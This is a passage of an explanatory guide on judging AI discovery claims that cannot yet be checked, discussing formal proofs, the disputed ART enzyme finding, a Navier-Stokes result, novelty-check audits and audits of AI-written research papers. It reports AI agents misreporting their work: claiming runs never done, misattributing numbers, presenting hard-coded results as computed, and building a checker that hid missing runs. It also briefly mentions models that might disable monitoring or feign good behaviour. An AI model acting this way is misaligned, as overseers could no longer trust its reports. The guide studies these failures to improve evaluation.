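# Evaluating AI claims of discovery where no ground truth can be checked

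## What it means for a discovery claim to have no checkable answer

A discovery claim is a statement, offered as both true and new, about the world, a mathematical object or an AI system. AI systems, alone or working with people, now make many such claims, announcing proofs, gene functions, drug targets and findings about the safety of other AI systems. People usually judge a claim by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the correct answer, established independently of the claim and of the judgement under test. A teacher marking sums has an answer key, and a weather forecaster can check a forecast against the next day's weather. Many discovery claims have no ground truth available when someone must decide whether to believe them, and a few may never have one.

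The shortage is partly a matter of pace. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright argues that AI proposes explanations faster than laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review can process them, so testing ideas has become harder than having them. A comparison between mathematics and other fields shows that pace is not the only cause.

### A proof that a computer can check

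On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct within a day, though nobody could read 17 million lines in that time.

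The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for the verdict. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that several are used because a bug in one checker will hopefully be absent from the next. AI models had exposed a spate of such bugs earlier in 2026, and Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

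Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work on his university's computers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. The 22 November draft of his readable guide to the proof ran to 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could be sure of the result while they were still working out how to explain it.

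Even here, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and well studied. But in a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, the relevant definitions fill around 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked a crucial part of them.

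Suppose an AI system claims that a little-studied gene helps cells repair their DNA. Nobody can derive this from axioms. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed axioms (quantum mechanics and gravity are not even consistent with each other), so the method that works for proofs does not carry over to them. Biologists can switch the gene off and see what happens to the cells, but each experiment can support the claim only to a degree. Or suppose the claim is a forecast that a new AI model will not disable its own monitoring once it runs a company's computers. There is no theorem to prove, and the only decisive observation would be the model disabling its monitoring, which everyone wants to avoid.

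### Why the answer may be missing

The gene claim and the forecast both lack an answer key, but for different reasons, and the reason determines whether waiting will help.

A claim about a gene goes unchecked mostly for lack of time and money, since the right experiments exist, at least in outline. The same is true of a claim about a drug target, where the test is a clinical trial. This kind of ignorance is the most likely to be resolved, but only if someone pays for the test, and a claim that looks dull may never be tested.

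The forecast about the AI model cannot be checked because the test is unsafe to run. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm to see whether it does any. They must instead study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, small models with deliberately implanted faults, and readings of a model's internal activity, and then judge how far the results carry over. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Better stand-ins can reduce the uncertainty, but waiting is a poor remedy, because good behaviour when little is at stake does not show what the system would do when much is, and the full answer may come only when the harm occurs.

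A third obstacle is disagreement about what would count as an answer. Take a claim to have found the correct definition of agency, meaning what makes something a pursuer of goals rather than merely a mechanism. Two experts can accept every theorem that follows from the definition and still disagree about whether it captures agency. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, lists this kind of work among research that experiments cannot currently settle. Time alone does little to resolve such disagreements, as the age of some philosophical disputes suggests. Occasionally such a question becomes testable. Researchers first discussed AI systems that feign good behaviour as a theoretical possibility, and could run experiments on parts of the idea once models had become capable enough.

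Finally, people may be unable to follow the argument for a claim. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, a team led by Johan Commelin then verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it. A formal checker can therefore remove this obstacle completely, but the obstacle may grow where no such checker applies. Bowkis and colleagues expect that a case for the safety of a very capable AI could rest on arguments that no human can evaluate, which would leave reviewers no way to find errors in them.

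A single claim can face several of these obstacles at once. For example, the claim that a powerful model is safe may be dangerous to test and hard to follow, and people may disagree about what would establish it. Timing can also prevent checking. Carlsmith observes that predictions about the future usually do have a true answer, but that it is unavailable when someone has to judge the work.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and three kinds of research

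Bowkis and colleagues, who study the automation of science, describe the same difficulty by placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree.

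Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it on little evidence, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. Physics recovered because other people could test its hypotheses and build on those that survived. Psychology, where tests are less conclusive, corrects itself less well. AI safety research may not be able to correct a mistake in time if an over-optimistic verdict leads a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

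Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they mainly ask whether some precise measurement improved, such as how well a language model predicts internet text. In normal science, which for him includes biology, physics and mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, neither experiment nor formal proof can help much, so people can only think about the work and argue over it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He thinks humans have a fairly strong record in normal science but a weak one in conceptual research, because disagreement there is so widespread and persistent.

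Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how its claims can be evaluated, not by the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research on his definition because scientists could test it with predictions and mathematics. This distinction helps address the objection that ordinary science is full of conceptual judgement. For example, two experiments on how fast nerve cells reabsorb a chemical messenger may each repeat perfectly and still disagree, because one of them measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Repeating either experiment will never expose the confusion, so somebody has to think of that explanation. A further experiment can then usually test it, which keeps the question within normal science.

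The two accounts differ somewhat on AI safety itself. Carlsmith considers much of the field to be normal science, and unusually well equipped, because researchers can experiment on a model's behaviour and internals at the speed of a computer. Bowkis and colleagues stress how many fuzzy choices go into work that looks precise, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test, and how to interpret what the model did. The positions are closer than they sound. Other researchers can check that an experiment came out as reported, but they can't check the inference from that result to "this system is safe" in the same way, and Carlsmith himself grants that building a case for safety is partly a conceptual project.

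### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A few statistical terms describe how well a judge (the person, panel or model that rates a claim) performs. For example, one source might make 1,000 claims of one kind, and the truth about each might later become known.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Judge rejects | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
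| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A positive is a claim that the judge accepts, and a negative is one that the judge rejects. Either is called true if the judge's verdict was right and false if it was wrong. The base rate is the share of claims of a given kind, from a given source, that are correct, without considering the evidence for any particular claim. Here it is 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

This judge is right about 890 of the 1,000 claims and wrongly accepts only a tenth of the false ones, but 90 of the 170 claims it accepts, or 53%, are false. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the proportion of accepted claims that are false, averaged over many batches like this one. People often confuse it with the proportion of false claims that are accepted, which is 10% in the table. The two figures differ so widely because false claims outnumber true ones nine to one at the start. Bayes' rule, the formula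 for revising a probability in light of evidence, expresses this effect exactly.

A judge is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they assign 80% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't show that a judge can tell true claims from false ones. Someone who assigned 10% to every claim in the table would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between any of them.

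Without ground truth, no one can fill in the two middle columns of the table. An observer sees that the judge accepted 170 claims and rejected 830, but cannot tell from this how many verdicts were right, because a judge who accepted claims by drawing lots could produce the same totals.

### Rare claims with high stakes

For common kinds of claim, some answers eventually arrive, and those cases show roughly how far to trust the source on the rest. Rare claims offer no such record. Even if a quarter of a source's claims were false in the long run, it would still get ten comparable claims in a row right about once in eighteen tries, assuming its errors were independent. Ten correct claims are therefore weak support for a claim on which a great deal depends, and for many of the most serious claims nobody has even ten comparable cases.

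In a current example from cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government, and they urged a faster move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods. The secrecy may be justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the finding. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule, which is decent evidence that they believe the finding but weaker evidence that it is correct.

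An outsider who believes a false alarm here would rush through an expensive migration, while one who dismisses a real weakness would leave secrets exposed to whoever finds it next. Claims about AI safety carry the same two risks. Wrongly accepting that a model is safe may put a dangerous system into use, while rejecting a sound safety finding may hold back a useful system or discard a protection that works. Someone who always accepts or always rejects such claims will avoid one kind of error but remain exposed to the other.

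To judge a claim of this kind, evaluators first establish what it asserts and what is new in it, then check that the reported work took place and that the conclusion follows from the data. Next they estimate how likely the claim is to be true, control false discoveries when there are many claims, and test the AI's stated confidence and the judges themselves. Critics then search for errors, with safeguards against rewarding persuasion over correctness. Finally, evaluators decide what to do with the claim and how to report it.

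## Stating exactly what is claimed, and what is new in it

An announcement of a discovery usually makes several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The AI system and any people working with it report an observation and say what it means. Most announcements add that the finding is new and that the AI made it without help. But specialists may already know about a real pattern, a new pattern may be meaningless, and an AI may find something true and important after a person has told it where to look. Evaluators therefore write out each claim and judge it separately.

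### The enzyme announcement, statement by statement

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar molecular system in viruses that infect bacteria. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic credits Claude with the find, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic reports that the system has repeats like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the new system does.

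Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One candidate consisted of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long array of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

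| Kind of statement | What Anthropic claimed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A repeat array and a partner gene lie beside a known enzyme, and separate RNA copies of the repeats appear during infection | The repeats are absent from the original sequences, or other laboratories cannot detect the RNAs |
| Interpretation | The RNAs may direct the enzyme, somewhat as guide sequences direct CRISPR | The enzyme is inactive, or works just as well without the array |
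| Novelty | Nobody had noticed the array and the partner gene | Someone described them earlier |
| Autonomy | Claude found the system with only high-level direction | People pointed Claude to it, or Claude had met another team's description |

The observation has the best support. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats, and Anthropic's human scientists detected the RNAs in the laboratory, though outside reviewers have not yet assessed the work.

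The interpretation is much weaker. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that the RNAs suggest a system "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". They also concede, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". The comparison with CRISPR therefore rests on how the parts are laid out. In a passage that Manney quotes in *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (2026), Anthropic argues that only a handful of other systems share these features, and that all of them are programmable. This argument from analogy is a good reason to study ART further, but it falls well short of showing that Claude found a new gene editor.

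Claims about autonomy need to be split further by project stage. According to Anthropic's post, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report describes a search that ran "without human intervention" until it produced written reports, and a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These accounts are compatible if "found" refers only to the search. Even in the search, Yoon and colleagues made one important choice by picking reverse transcriptases as their test case. Their session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by reading the DNA directly, which is decent evidence about who spotted the pattern but doesn't do much to establish who decided where to look.

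### Who already knew?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team already had the finding. He first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which are viruses with unusually large genomes. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", he told the New York Times, as quoted in Bot Mutiny. He told CNN that the two pieces of work were "essentially the same finding."

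Mestre's team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it. He worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he cannot show that it did. According to Recul, he finds it more plausible that the search drew on far more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

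Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The company also said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review.

The dispute is about whether Mestre's team saw the array first and whether its work reached Claude. Anthropic's denial about transcripts addresses only the second question. On the first, Anthropic refers to published work and Mestre to unpublished work, so both may be right. Dated drafts could support Mestre's account, but outsiders have not been able to compare them with Anthropic's report. They also cannot inspect Anthropic's training data.

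Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times, "Many of us know about these systems." It is unclear whether he meant the enzymes, which Anthropic agrees were known, or the enzymes together with their repeats. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways. Anyone claiming novelty has to specify what is supposed to be new (here the array and the partner gene) and to whom, because something can be new to the published literature and still be familiar to several laboratories.

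If Mestre is right about what his team saw, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker but its observation is more credible, because a second group has reported the same repeats.

### The quarrel over the word "discovery"

Many of the biologists who objected accepted that the pattern was there. One argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, MIT Technology Review similarly argued that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work, which did not amount to a discovery.

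Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive, calling the work "genuinely intriguing" and saying he thought it deserved further investigation. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real change in having an agent take a broad direction and then judge for itself what matters in the data, though he too thought that most of the work lies in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was less enthusiastic, pointing out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and saying that such systems do grunt work very well under expert direction.

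Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for using a word. An evaluator can avoid it by rewriting the headline without the word: "Claude agents surveying reverse transcriptases flagged an array of repeats beside a known enzyme. Its function is unknown, and a team in Copenhagen says it had already seen the repeats." Both sides could accept that version, and it makes clear what remains to be checked.

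### A correct proof of something else

Mathematical claims look easier to state exactly, but readers can still mistake what a theorem settles. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up". These equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity, and f an external force such as gravity. A solution blows up if a smooth flow reaches infinite speed at some point, which no real fluid does. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a solution can blow up. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI had certified its proof in Lean.

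The proof is correct, and it settles an official version of the problem. The mathematician Charles Fefferman's problem statement, written for the institute in 2000, includes an option C that lets the solver choose an external force as well as a starting flow. OpenAI's model found a blow-up that uses such a force. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no external force (f = 0). A blow-up without a force would also settle option C, because zero is one of the forces the solver may choose, but a blow-up that needs a force does not settle whether one can occur without it.

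The mathematician Luis Silvestre agreed that the prize problem is settled, but told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that "the most important problem is unsolved." Diego Córdoba, who developed the underlying method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defended the use of a force, arguing that every known fluid is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is very contrived, unlike anything in nature. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the method cannot produce a blow-up without such a force. Their result leaves open whether a fluid without an external force could blow up in some other way.

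Lean could not have exposed this mismatch, because the proof resolved the official question and many readers had a different one in mind. In the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier, by contrast, the code misstated the theorem. The safeguard is to write out every assumption in the theorem, including what the solver was free to choose, and ask specialists whether the question they care about allows the same freedom.

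The proof's origins were also in dispute. On the eve of the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Levent Alpöge had produced a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress during the previous week and used their method on the full Navier–Stokes problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, replied, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently and by different means. But the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Bubeck said the model developed it over the weekend, which was after OpenAI had heard of their progress, if Buckmaster is right. This timing makes the allegation possible but doesn't prove it. Both groups could also have built on the approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had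 laid out over the preceding years.

### Accuracy by kind of statement

Splitting a report into statements also lets evaluators measure where an AI system tends to go wrong. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system of the same name, built by Edison Scientific. Given a dataset and a research objective, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers in parallel, then writes reports in which every statement cites either an analysis or a publication.

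The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation combining the two. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and marked each one as supported or refuted.

| Origin of statement | Share that experts supported |
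|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The sample contained few interpretations, which raises the overall figure of 79.4%. The percentages correspond to 47 of 55 analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and only 11 of 19 interpretations. With 19 cases, the true rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and three reports may not represent the system's work in general. Even so, a reader should not apply the 79.4% to interpretations, which are usually the statements that make a report sound like a discovery.

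One of the Kosmos runs shows the difference between the two kinds of statement. Mitchener and colleagues gave the system unpublished measurements of chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. It reproduced the original team's measured changes almost exactly, and agreed with them that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the explanation that the brain was making more of them from scratch, but the data could not settle that point because they recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast it was being produced.

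The same run also illustrates a way to test whether a system can find things for itself. The original result was unpublished, so Kosmos could not have looked it up. In another success, Kosmos reproduced a published finding without opening the paper during the run. This is weaker evidence of independent reasoning, because the finding might have been in the training data of the language models inside Kosmos.

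### Testing novelty with publication dates

Novelty is one of the few parts of a discovery claim that can be judged against known answers even when nobody can check the idea itself. Because publications carry dates, evaluators can choose a cutoff, give a novelty check only work from before it, and see whether the check flags old ideas and passes ones that researchers published later. If an AI model does the judging, its training data must also end before the cutoff, or its judgements may draw on the later papers.

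In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this method to audit seven existing checks on 1,060 research proposals, with a cutoff of March 2026. To produce old ideas that looked new, they had an AI model rewrite 95 papers from after the cutoff as proposals, each in four ways, ranging from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. Each check received a proposal and a small pool of earlier papers. It should have rejected the proposal if the pool included the source paper, and passed it if the researchers had removed the source, because the proposal was then new relative to the pool.

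To collect new ideas, researchers had a model generate 3,000 proposals from 30 recent papers. They kept 400 that contained at least one contribution found in later papers and none found in the earlier pool of papers. A check that rejected these proposals was rejecting ideas that were later published.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Same proposals rejected with the source removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
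|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

A high catch rate means little by itself. The filter in the first row caught every disguised paper, but it also rejected nearly everything else. ScholarEval rejected nothing, so it passed every new idea but also every disguised paper. The auditors had to set the pass mark themselves for ResearchAgent, AI-Scientist-v2 and ScholarEval, so those rows partly reflect their choices. Most of the checks traded one error for the other, but CoI-Agent largely avoided both, so this common weakness isn't inevitable.

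ClaimNov, the auditors' own check, works on individual claims. A language model extracts up to four claims from a proposal, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete). The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, giving the best match a weight of 1, the next ½, then ¼, and so on. For example, if a claim had only three matches, rated 5, 3 and 2, the ratings would become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The coverage would be (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625) ÷ 1.75 = 0.75, and the novelty score would be 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. A stronger model then reads the claims and their matches and passes or fails the proposal as a whole.

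That last step matters. When Liu and colleagues instead failed any proposal with one central claim that looked old, they caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 56.8% of the later-published ideas, since most good research reuses something. In a further test, they inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new proposals. A good check should pass these proposals and identify the paper the contribution came from. ClaimNov passed 91 and CoI-Agent passed 76, but ClaimNov ranked the right paper first for only 25, so a person would still have to search for the earlier work.

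ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals in the table is also not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for proposals that share a source. The audit covers only AI research in English. It gave each check a fixed list of papers, so it did not test whether the check could find an obscure earlier paper in the whole literature. The same AI model wrote and judged the proposals, which may have introduced bias. Another model decided which ideas counted as later published, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

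A test based on publication dates also misses unpublished knowledge, so ART would count as new even if Mestre's drafts describe every part of it.

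## Checking that the reported work was done

People can check an AI system's account of its work even when they can't check its conclusion. Nobody can yet say whether the little-studied gene in the earlier example helps cells repair their DNA. But suppose the system reports that it compared 40 cell samples, ran the analysis ten times and found an average difference of 0.31. Anyone with its files can find out whether the data cover 40 samples and whether there were ten runs that averaged 0.31.

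For computational work, the record consists mainly of code, result files and logs, the files where a program notes its steps and results as it runs. An auditor compares these with the written report to check whether its numbers come from the runs it describes, whether the code follows the stated method, and whether the system made all the runs reported. A failed audit removes much of the reason for believing the conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false, since a careless researcher can still be right.

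### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of audit to unsolved research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or former ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine AI agents (models that can write and run code by themselves for hours) then attempted every problem, producing 135 papers.

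Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a full description of the task, including the rules of conduct. It had to hand in a new paper with its own code and logs. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted any that stopped early, up to five times.

The scientists also listed the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. An AI model drafted these as detailed questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to the questions and task descriptions. For example, one problem called for a faster way to choose the next measurement in an automated experiment. The draft required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. After editing, the top result required matching the final accuracy of two existing methods with at most half the measurements on at least four of the five functions.

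The questions fall under three conditions. Integrity means that the paper contains no fabrication and no claims that the record cannot support. Completeness means that the agent has supplied everything required, and sufficiency means that the work meets the standard the scientist set.

Such conditions can partly replace an answer key. The scientist doesn't know the best way to choose measurements but does know some conditions that any good answer must meet, so a paper that misses one fails. Meeting them all doesn't show that a claim is true, because a method might succeed on the test functions but fail on real samples, or the scientist might have overlooked a condition. Where false claims far outnumber true ones, as in the earlier batch of 1,000, most claims that pass could be false.

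None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Papers passing completeness | Papers passing sufficiency | Integrity questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% to 66.5% |

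The other six were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A single wrong answer was enough to fail a condition. Even when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the questions, 104 papers still failed on integrity, including every paper from these six agents.

The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which occurred in 90 papers. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the record, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Many papers had several faults. Only two contained results that the agent had typed into the code and presented as computed. The researchers call the failing papers "not honest", but some of these faults could come from carelessness, and reviewers can seldom tell carelessness from dishonesty by reading a log.

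Even more papers, 128 in all, lacked adequate records, such as a dated plan written before the tests or a log for each training run. Without such records, an auditor can do little to check that the work was done, even if the science is good.

To see how the faults arose, Lee and colleagues examined the step-by-step records of 64 attempts by seven of the agents, leaving out GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings each, but its launch script included them in only one setting. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list instead of the plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. An outside auditor who relied on that checker would also have missed those four runs.

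### When the judge is also a contestant

GPT-6-Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and its own scored highest. Language models can recognise and prefer their own writing, so the result needs some independent support.

The researchers first checked reliability by having each model grade 52 papers four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times on 86.5% of the papers, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. This consistency is a reason to prefer GPT-6-Astra as a judge, but the model could still be consistently biased in its own favour.

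They also asked the original scientists to comment on three anonymous follow-ups to each paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' comments on whether a follow-up had met its goal. Among the comments that its questions covered, it agreed with 83% of those on major weaknesses and 64% of those on scientific quality. These figures are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they appear, because the comments were mostly criticisms and a judge that failed every follow-up would also have agreed with most of them. The scientists were not asked whether the numbers matched the logs, and none of the follow-ups they read came from GPT-6-Astra.

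*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful test by having 30 of the papers regraded by Claude Opus 5.5, which is made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Claude also rated the OpenAI agents the cleanest, failing them on 1.3% of integrity questions, compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's agents and 23.9% for the models whose weights anyone can download. Self-preference by GPT-6-Astra is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's lead.

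The number of passes is less certain. Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra passed 6, and nobody has established which is closer to the truth. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, though that difference could easily be chance. Even the finding that no paper met all three conditions depends slightly on the judge. In the repeated gradings by Lee and colleagues, Claude passed one of the 52 papers on all three conditions at least once, but not every time.

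### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that searching an agent's files for each number in its paper misses most of the unsupported numbers, because they are misattributed. A misattributed number appears in the files, but it belongs to a different experiment, run, dataset or statistic from the one the paper describes.

One agent reported an accuracy measure of 0.9992 for its new method, but that figure belonged to the older method it was compared with. Another reported a standard deviation, which measures spread, as if it were an average error. In a third case, the reported cost of a quantum circuit was 1.57, but the only match for that number was a log entry showing that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

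Human annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 papers. Of these numbers, 211 were reported results and most of the rest were settings. The annotators traced 158 of the results to the right source. Of the other 53, 47 were misattributed and 6 were missing from the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. Their adjusted figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked proper support, though this estimate rests on few papers. The annotators were members of the research team, but they did not see the program's verdicts while they worked, and two of them agreed on 94% of the numbers they both labelled.

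A simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files hold so many values that almost any number will match something. When the researchers altered the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files.

Their alternative is a program that uses no AI model and compares the words around a number with the words that label each matching entry in the result files. If C is the set of words around the number and E the set of words in the label, the score is:

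|C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, vague labels that overlap with almost any text. With six words around the number, four in the label and three in common, the score is 3 ÷ (√7 × √6), or about 0.46. The program then tries ten false values close to the real one. It certifies a number only if it scores at least 0.12 and higher than all ten false values.

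Annotators had traced 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified (92%) to the right source. But the program finds only about a third of the properly supported numbers. In the part of the sample set aside for a final test, 19 of the 31 results it did not certify were traceable. A person should therefore check any number the program does not certify, because assuming it is unsupported would be wrong more often than right. An AI model given the same evidence found far more of the properly supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On results not used to tune either method, annotators had traced 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted.

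The program certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers on average, which supports that agent's high marks without relying on a model judge, though only four of its papers were small enough to process. Claude Opus 5.5 did well with the official judge, but the program certified just 14% of its numbers. The judge had only two or three questions per paper about tracing numbers, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it therefore checked the headline figures and missed the rest.

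Their finding is about numbers, so it should not be used as a general defence of the agents. An agent that makes nine runs but reports ten has described work it did not do, even if every figure in its tables is real.

### The paper alone, or the paper with its logs and code

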